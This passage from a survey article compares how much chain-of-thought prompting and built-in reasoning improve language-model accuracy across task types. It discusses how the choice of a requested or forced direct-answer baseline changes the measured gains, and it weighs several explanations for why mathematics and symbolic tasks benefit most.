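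Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored almost the same with reasoning on and off, possibly because the switch did not work. Larni and colleagues' log lists zero reasoning tokens for Gemma even with reasoning on, and with four examples in the prompt, the scores in the two modes are identical on four of the six tasks. Larni and colleagues instead suggest that reasoning adds nothing useful on tasks this easy for the model.

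The third comparison involves DeepSeek-R1-32B, which is trained to reason. It averaged 69.7% over the six tasks in reasoning mode and 51.5% in non-reasoning mode. Larni and colleagues note that the model still reasoned in non-reasoning mode, and that the setting only stopped them from counting the reasoning. In that mode, 37.7% of its replies contained no usable answer, compared with 2.7% in reasoning mode. The 18-point difference therefore reflects unusable replies more than the value of reasoning.

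The evidence for written steps is stronger in counting tasks. Larni and colleagues grouped English words by how many tokens each one has. Models with reasoning off counted the letters correctly for 97.7% of one-token words but only 46.2% of words with six or more tokens. With reasoning on, the figures were 100% and 75%. The reasoning-on and reasoning-off groups contain partly different models, and words with more tokens are also longer, so the 29-point difference on the hardest words does not isolate the effect of reasoning. A gain is plausible, though, because writing a word out letter by letter gives the model separate tokens to count.

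### What causes the losses

Liu and colleagues' main explanation is that some information, such as the shape of a face, is hard to put into words. Two of their checks suggest that this explanation is incomplete. In an easier version of the face task, the five candidates had different descriptions, so words should have helped. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 32% when it wrote out steps, a larger loss than on the original task. In an easier version of the vehicle task, they replaced the licence plate with a 0 or a 1 that matched the class exactly. That rule can be stated in one short sentence, but GPT-4o failed to learn the labels in 29 of 30 trials when it wrote out steps.

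A better explanation for the vehicle results is that the reasoning steps drew GPT-4o towards the wrong feature. When prompted to focus on the licence plate and check for earlier matches, it learned every label by the second pass, with or without steps. Similar guidance helped much less on the grammar task, where telling GPT-4o to look for pairs of neighbouring letters raised its score with steps only from 64.4% to 68.4%. GPT-4o may learn a grammar from 15 strings better by answering directly than by writing out steps.

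Badly formatted replies explain some losses but not the main ones. They account for Llama's sharp drop on the apartments task and for nearly all of DeepSeek-R1's shortfall on palindromes with four examples, where 85.0% of its replies were right and 14.8% unusable. Qwen3.6-27B had no unreadable replies on that palindrome test and still lost 6.6 points. For faces, Liu and colleagues checked whether step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o confuse the order of the pictures by showing it only two faces and asking whether they belonged to the same person. Accuracy still fell from 72% to 62%, although with 100 pairs a difference of that size could be chance.

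Ceiling effects also matter, since a model that is nearly always right has little room to improve but can still lose accuracy if chain-of-thought prompting turns correct answers into wrong ones. This fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three-point loss on face recognition, but it cannot explain GPT-4o's 23-point fall on the grammar task or Claude 3 Opus's fall from 44.0% to 29.6% on face recognition.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

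There appears to be no published rerun of the grammar, face or vehicle tasks on models from 2025 or 2026, so the evidence on newer models comes from related tests. Zheng and colleagues compared three reasoning models with the direct answers of four ordinary models on three of their pattern datasets. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, within the direct answers' range of 22.5% to 28.4%, while the smaller QwQ-32B and o1-mini scored 13.5% and 18.7%. The reasoning models wrote about 40 times as much text as the ordinary ones.

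In studies from 2026, the effect of reasoning depends on the kind of question. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense puzzles, extended reasoning helped with questions where a speaker's real meaning differs from the literal one. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the model sometimes started with the right answer and abandoned it after further reasoning. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea from grammar learning to tests of unconscious bias, which may rely on the same kind of learned association. Reasoning lowered the measured bias only in some cases, and the experiments also showed limits to the parallel with human thinking.

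## The gain compared across tasks

Most studies of chain-of-thought prompting cover one kind of task and use their own models, prompts and scores, so their gains are hard to compare. Anand and colleagues make the same point about reasoning research in general, where a gain may come from the prompt, retrieved documents or the structure of the benchmark. Two large studies help with the comparison. Sprague and colleagues collected published comparisons and then ran their own on a single set of models. Ariel and colleagues measured how much the gain depends on how a tester gets the direct answer.

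### What 110 papers reported

Sprague and colleagues started with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language processing. They kept the 516 that used the phrase "chain of thought" or its abbreviation at least twice, and read those to find the 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets.

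The researchers counted a comparison only if both scores came from the same model on the same dataset, on a scale from 0 to 100. If a paper tried several prompts, they used the best chain-of-thought prompt and the best direct-answer prompt. They left out models that take images, models fine-tuned for chain-of-thought and systems that use outside tools. They also left out methods that call the model several times, such as voting over many answers, because these use much more computing power than a direct answer.

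Symbolic and algorithmic tasks had the largest average gain, at 14.2 points, followed by mathematics at 12.3 and logical reasoning at 6.9. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the average score across those three categories from 45.5 to 56.9, and across all the others from 56.1 to 56.8. Sprague and colleagues do not count that 0.7-point gain as a success for written steps, which take more computing to produce. They argue that a fair test would give the direct answer the same amount of computing, for instance by combining answers to several prompts.

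The 0.7 average can combine metrics whose points are not equivalent, because the rule about scales excludes ratings from 1 to 5 but allows accuracy, F1 and reference-based metrics. An average can also be near zero because gains and losses cancel out.

Some tasks outside the three categories showed large gains, and Sprague and colleagues looked at the ten biggest. The largest was on BIG-Bench Hard, much of which is algorithmic. One of its tasks is nominally about navigation but mostly requires counting steps, and another requires deducing when an event could have happened. A few cases fit the three categories less well. One paper reported a large gain in judging the quality of dialogues, using a private dataset, while two papers on scoring essays found none. Chain-of-thought also helped when models had to state how confident they were.

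The explanation for the outliers risks being circular. The researchers assigned the categories from task descriptions, without looking at the scores, but they looked for symbolic elements in the outliers after seeing that these tasks had gained. Someone who looks hard enough can find a small symbolic step in most tasks.

### Fourteen models on the same tests

Their own experiments avoid some of these problems, since all 14 models answered the same questions from 20 datasets. They use "soft reasoning" to mean questions that rest on common sense and ordinary language but need more than a simple inference, such as the MuSR murder mysteries. The table shows average scores without worked examples, in percent. The last column, calculated from the other scores, shows the net reduction in wrong answers when models reasoned in steps, as a share of the wrong direct answers.

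| Category | Direct answer | With steps | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 | 36 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 | 20 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 | 16 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 | 5 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 | 4 |

The last column matters because models that already get three quarters of the commonsense questions right have much less room to improve than models that get a quarter of the mathematics right. The gain in mathematics is about thirty times the gain in commonsense, but about nine or ten times after allowing for that room. The gain on knowledge questions is close to that on the symbolic tests, largely because MMLU and MMLU Pro include calculations, and most of the gain on them came from questions with an equals sign.

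The mathematics figure is probably too low. One of its four datasets is GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, so guessing would give 25%. The 14 models averaged 23.6% on it with direct answers and 23.7% with steps, and even Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 25.4% with steps. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) got 49.9% from Llama 3.3 70B with direct answers, while Sprague and colleagues got 25.9% from the similar Llama 3.1 70B. A fault in the set-up seems likelier than all 14 models being no better than chance. Without GPQA, the average gain in mathematics is about 37 points.

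Most of the non-symbolic tests are multiple choice, so free-form answers are a useful check. On BiGGen Bench, a second model rates each response from 1 to 5, and the score is the share of responses rated 4 or 5. Planning the response first raised the average score across 14 models only from 71.5% to 72.3%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 12 points and Qwen 2 7B lost 24.

The choice of prompt made little difference. Sprague and colleagues tried four well-known step-by-step instructions with Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets, and no instruction did consistently better than the rest. Adding worked examples changed the size of some gains but hardly changed which datasets showed a gain, except for the team-allocation problems in MuSR.

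### Reasoning inside the direct answer

All of these gains depend on the model not writing out its reasoning when it is asked for only an answer. Ariel and colleagues looked at 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing prevented the model from reasoning in writing before it answered.

They then tested 29 open-weight models, with up to 35 billion parameters, on GSM8K, MATH-500, BIG-Bench Hard and HotpotQA. Each model answered every question in three conditions: with "Let's think step by step", under the requested baseline and under the forced baseline. They repeated this with 24 randomly drawn prompt layouts.

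An answer to the request counted as long if it exceeded 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline, and *w* is the share of long answers. On average, models gave long answers to 43% of the questions in each of the two mathematics tests and 32% in BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, *w* ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

A long answer may contain no reasoning, since a model may just repeat the question. Ariel and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read 2,525 of the answers and check each for at least one step that the question had not supplied. It found such a step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, and in at most 1% of the short ones. So w overstates how often a model reasons, but it misses very little reasoning, and anyone can count it without an answer key.

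The wording of the request changed w a good deal. Every GSM8K answer was long when the request did not mention working, and a third were still long when it forbade working "under any circumstances". Forced answers scored about the same under every wording.

Because models differ so much in w, the choice of baseline changes how they rank by gain. Suppose two models both score 30% on forced answers. With steps, model A reaches 80% and model B reaches 75%, so A gains 50 points and B gains 45. Now suppose A reasons in 60% of its requested answers and B never does. A's requested score already includes much of the benefit, so its gain over that baseline is only about 20 points, and B appears to gain more. Ariel and colleagues found such reversals in 20% of model pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Changing the prompt layout while keeping the same baseline reversed only 4%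 to 8% of pairs.

The choice of baseline can also change a general conclusion. Kojima and colleagues reported that the gain grows with model size. Ariel and colleagues checked this in eight series, each made up of models that differ only in size. On MATH-500, the gain grew with size in seven series against the requested baseline and in four against the forced one.

### A correction, and a flagship model

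If long requested answers score as well as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones score the same as forced answers, there is a simple way to get from one gain to the other. Let C be the accuracy with chain-of-thought, F the accuracy of forced answers and R the accuracy of requested ones. Then

R = w × C + (1 − w) × F,

and subtracting both sides from C gives

C − R = (1 − w) × (C − F).

The gain over the requested baseline is the gain over the forced baseline, shrunk by the share of answers that were long.

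The effect can be large, as it was for Qwen4-Max. With its built-in reasoning switched off, this model was the most accurate of the 36 in the study on both mathematics tests. On the 398 MATH-500 questions with a numerical answer, it gave long answers to 79% of the requests. It gained 16.0 points over the forced baseline, so the formula predicts a gain of (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 = 3.4 points over the requested baseline. The measured gain was 2.7 points.

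The formula is only approximate. On MATH-500, the 29 open-weight models got 38.0% of questions right when they gave long answers to the request. They scored 17.7% on the same questions when forced and 46.9% with chain-of-thought, so the long answers gave about 70% of the full benefit. Still, the correction cut the number of reversals from 84 of 406 pairs to 24 on MATH-500, and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. It did not help on HotpotQA, where an answer can be long because it is a long name.

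Qwen4-Max also answered 100 questions from each of the four tests. Its scores, in percent, were:

| Test | Requested | Forced | With steps | Gain over requested | Gain over forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9 | 90.2 | 96.3 | +1.4 | +6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 95.5 | 83.9 | 98.9 | +3.3 | +15.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.0 | 75.9 | 92.0 | +8.0 | +16.2 |
| HotpotQA | 63.5 | 63.9 | 66.0 | +2.4 | +2.0 |

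Against the forced baseline, written steps help more on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard than on questions about Wikipedia passages, as is familiar. The gains over the requested baseline alone would suggest that mathematics no longer benefits more than those questions do. With 100 questions per test, the differences between GSM8K and HotpotQA are too small to read much into.

Forcing an answer by starting the model's reply can distort the measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash gained 0.8 points over its requested answers and 8.4 over its forced ones. Long answers explain only about one point of that difference. The rest comes from short answers that were worse when forced, which made the model appear to need steps. Forcing can also raise the baseline and make the gain look smaller. Qwen3.5-122B scored 40.2% on GSM8K when asked for the answer alone and 51.2%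 when forced.

Sin and colleagues also changed the accuracy of direct answers by telling 13 models to answer immediately and then justify the answer. The justification comes too late to help, but the instruction comes before the answer, and accuracy rose in 84.6% of 117 combinations of model and test. Most changes were a few points. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the ten open-weight models changed by between −1.7 and +2.2 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 60.9% to 70.6% on BIG-Bench Hard. Sin and colleagues suggest that a model that has to justify its answer prepares to do so while computing it.

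In earlier results, by contrast, LaMDA did no better when it gave its steps after the answer, and GPT-4.1 classified financial news worse when it had to explain its label afterwards. The effect evidently depends on the model and the task. Where the gains were larger, some models may also have included reasoning before the answer, as the models in the study by Ariel and colleagues often did.

### The falling value of the prompt

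*Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School, argues that chain-of-thought prompting is losing its value. For models without built-in reasoning, asking them to think step by step usually raised the average score a little, mostly in older or smaller models. It also made answers more variable, so models sometimes got questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right. For reasoning models the gain was negligible, and the replies took noticeably more time and tokens.

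Ariel and colleagues note that the Wharton researchers prompted for direct answers in two ways, by requesting the answer alone and by asking the question with no instruction. Many recent models write out steps in both cases. The small gains are therefore expected if the prompt requests something the model already does, and they do not show that the steps have stopped helping. Qwen4-Max would gain almost nothing from the prompt in such a test, yet it lost 15 points on MATH-500 when it had no room to write out steps.

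The two findings are useful to different people. Someone typing questions into a chat window wants to know whether to add the sentence, and for a recent model the answer is usually no. A company that wants to save money by making the model reply in a few words needs the other finding.

Measuring gains against the wrong baseline can lead a team to use chain-of-thought on the wrong models. Ariel and colleagues considered a team that can use it on only a third of its models and wants to pick those that gain most. If the team chose by gains over forced answers but then deployed its models with a request for the answer alone, each chosen model gained 13.1 points less on MATH-500, and 8.8 points less on GSM8K, than if the team had chosen by the matching baseline. A team that does not know which way it will deploy can split a small trial between the two baselines without making extra calls.

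### When built-in reasoning repays its cost

The same questions arise when a user can switch reasoning on. Eight of the models in the study by Ariel and colleagues have such a switch, seven of them from the Qwen family. Their average scores, in percent, were:

| Test | Forced | Requested | "Let's think step by step" | Built-in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.1 | 56.6 | 95.5 | 84.6 |
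| MATH-500 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 90.2 | 85.5 |

Built-in reasoning added 28 to 46 points to a direct answer, depending on the test and the baseline, but the plain prompt added more, mainly because built-in reasoning ran so long. About one reply in eight was still unfinished at 30,720 tokens, the limit for built-in reasoning and ten times the limit for the prompted steps. The models that rarely hit that limit came close to the prompted score on GSM8K and beat it on MATH-500. Under the prompt's limit of 3,072 tokens, built-in reasoning scored 51.7% on MATH-500, lower than a direct answer.

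Few studies switch reasoning on and off in the same model across many kinds of task. The results so far, from separate studies with different scores, are:

| Task | Models | Change with reasoning on | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Eight, mostly Qwen | +32.2 | Ariel and colleagues |
| Grade-school mathematics | The same eight | +28.0 | Ariel and colleagues |
| Emotions, 27 labels | Seven | +4.3 | Huang and Wang |
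| Film reviews, 2 labels | The same seven | +0.5 | Huang and Wang |
| Translation, including rarer languages | Five | +1.3 to +3.7 | Tencent's Hunyuan team |
| Palindromes, with four examples | Qwen3.6-27B | −6.6 | Larni and colleagues |
| Nested beliefs | Qwen3-8B | −7.7 | Gong and colleagues |

The models and scores differ too much for the exact order to be meaningful, but the gains in the two mathematics rows are several times larger than any below them. The table also leaves out the extra computing, which in translation raised scores by only a few points on a judge's scale.

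Sin and colleagues describe a similar range, from advanced mathematics and difficult programming, where long reasoning helps, to grade-school problems, summaries, factual questions and basic arithmetic, where models need little or none. To support this, they cite earlier work such as *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), which tests for both too much reasoning and too little. The gain also depends on the model, and Preet and colleagues (2026), whose results Ariel and colleagues list, found that turning reasoning on added between 2.1 and 12.7 points.

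### Does the symbolic divide survive?

The difference in gain between symbolic and other tasks could in principle have arisen because models reasoned even when prompted to answer directly. If they did this on commonsense questions but not on arithmetic, the measured gain on commonsense questions would be too small.

This is very unlikely. If the true gain on other tasks were 12.3 points, as in mathematics, instead of the measured 0.7, the formula would require 1 − w = 0.7 ÷ 12.3. Models would then have reasoned in about 94% of their direct answers on those tasks and in none on mathematics. Ariel and colleagues found that long answers were more common on the mathematics tests than on BIG-Bench Hard, so a correction would widen the gap.

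They also tested it directly by splitting BIG-Bench Hard into nine groups of algorithmic tasks and twelve of language tasks. The algorithmic tasks gained 14.5 points more than the language tasks against the requested baseline, and 18.2 more against the forced one. Suzgun and colleagues had assigned the labels years earlier, so this test avoids the circularity in the explanation of the outliers. On average, HotpotQA gained 0.9 points over requested answers and lost 1.3 against forced ones.

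Some earlier results would hardly change with a forced baseline:

- Sprague and colleagues checked where the answer began in each reply. In nearly all their direct conditions it came within the first 60 characters on average, which leaves no room for working.
- Wei and colleagues used worked examples that contained only answers. Ariel and colleagues found that five such examples cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%, so these examples hold a model back almost as well as force does.
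- Liu and colleagues cut replies off after 10 tokens in their tests of grammar and faces, so the large losses there are not an effect of the baseline.

Results are less reliable when a study used only a plain request for direct answers. Jin and colleagues did this for questions about images, where step-by-step reasoning added 6.1 points in mathematics and took away 4.8 in counting objects. If the models had reasoned in 40% of their direct answers (w = 0.4), the formula would turn these into a gain of about 10 points and a loss of 8. Dividing by 1 − w enlarges an effect without changing its sign, so a request that lets some reasoning through can hide part of a gain or loss but cannot reverse it. Zhang and Yu's comparison of prompts for emotions and sarcasm has the same weakness, although its average change was so close to zero that a correction would leave it small.

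A forced baseline barely makes sense for translation and summarisation because the answer is a long text. A tester cannot cut it off after a few words, and its length doesn't show whether the model reasoned. The best available check is to read the reply and look for notes or drafts before the final version.

### Why symbolic tasks gain more

One explanation, serial computation, is that a model can chain only a limited number of operations in one pass and needs to write down intermediate results to go further. If so, the gain should shrink on easy problems as models improve and persist on harder ones. The scores fit this pattern. In 2024, GPT-4o gained 37 points on GSM8K and 38 on MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500. Two years later, Qwen4-Max gained 6 points over forced answers on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500. Serial computation would also explain why written plans helped little in the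 experiment until the model carried them out in writing.

Serial computation does not fully explain why the gain from chain-of-thought prompting varies across tasks. FOLIO is as symbolic as any test, but the average gain on it across the 14 models was only 6.5 points, because choosing which premises to combine is a different problem from keeping track of results. Serial computation also doesn't explain why models can recall some facts only after reasoning, since there is nothing to compute.

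A second explanation is that the difference comes from the scoring, which certainly changes the size of a gain. Qwen3.5-122B appeared to gain 85.4 points on GSM8K, because it usually gave its direct answers without the box that the prompt asked for and the strict program marked them wrong. When Ariel and colleagues also accepted answers without the box, the gain fell to 56.8. On BIG-Bench Hard, the same change raised the median gain of the smaller models from 11.8 points to 20.5. Their median scores rose by more than 25 points both with steps and when asked for the answer alone. In the study by Sprague and colleagues, Llama 2 7B scored 8.3% on a logic test where guessing among three labels would give 33%. Much of its rise to 47.7% with steps therefore only brought it up to chance.

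But scoring alone seems unlikely to explain the divide. Commonsense and mathematics tests both have right answers, the difference remains after adjusting for how much room each task had to improve, and on BIG-Bench Hard it appears under both ways of scoring. Scoring is a more plausible explanation for translation and summarisation, where metrics reward closeness to one reference or to one judge's taste, and a real improvement of a few points could go unnoticed.

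The third explanation is training data. Textbooks and websites are full of worked solutions to mathematics problems, and developers have added many more. Few people write out how they decided that a review was positive. On this view, models gain on mathematics because they have learned what good mathematical steps look like. Results from small models support this. In 2022, every model with fewer than 10 billion parameters got worse on GSM8K when it wrote steps. Ariel and colleagues tested the smallest model in each of eight newer series, and at most three of the eight lost accuracy on any test. Training had changed much more than architecture in that time.

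If training fully explained the gain, though, teaching a model to reason about other tasks should produce similar gains. Sprague and colleagues leave open whether training in a specific method, such as eliminating options one by one, would do so. The closest evidence comes from translation, where training on drafts and revisions added half a point to the gain from the better translations in the data. The rotation puzzles are even harder to explain by training, because small transformers trained only on these puzzles still scored no better than chance when filler replaced their written steps.

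Serial computation therefore best explains which tasks can gain from chain-of-thought prompting, and training determines whether a given model does gain. Memorised answers complicate both claims, because they could shrink the measured gain on GSM8K and on commonsense tests that have been public for years. Sprague and colleagues' only check for this was to include some newer datasets.
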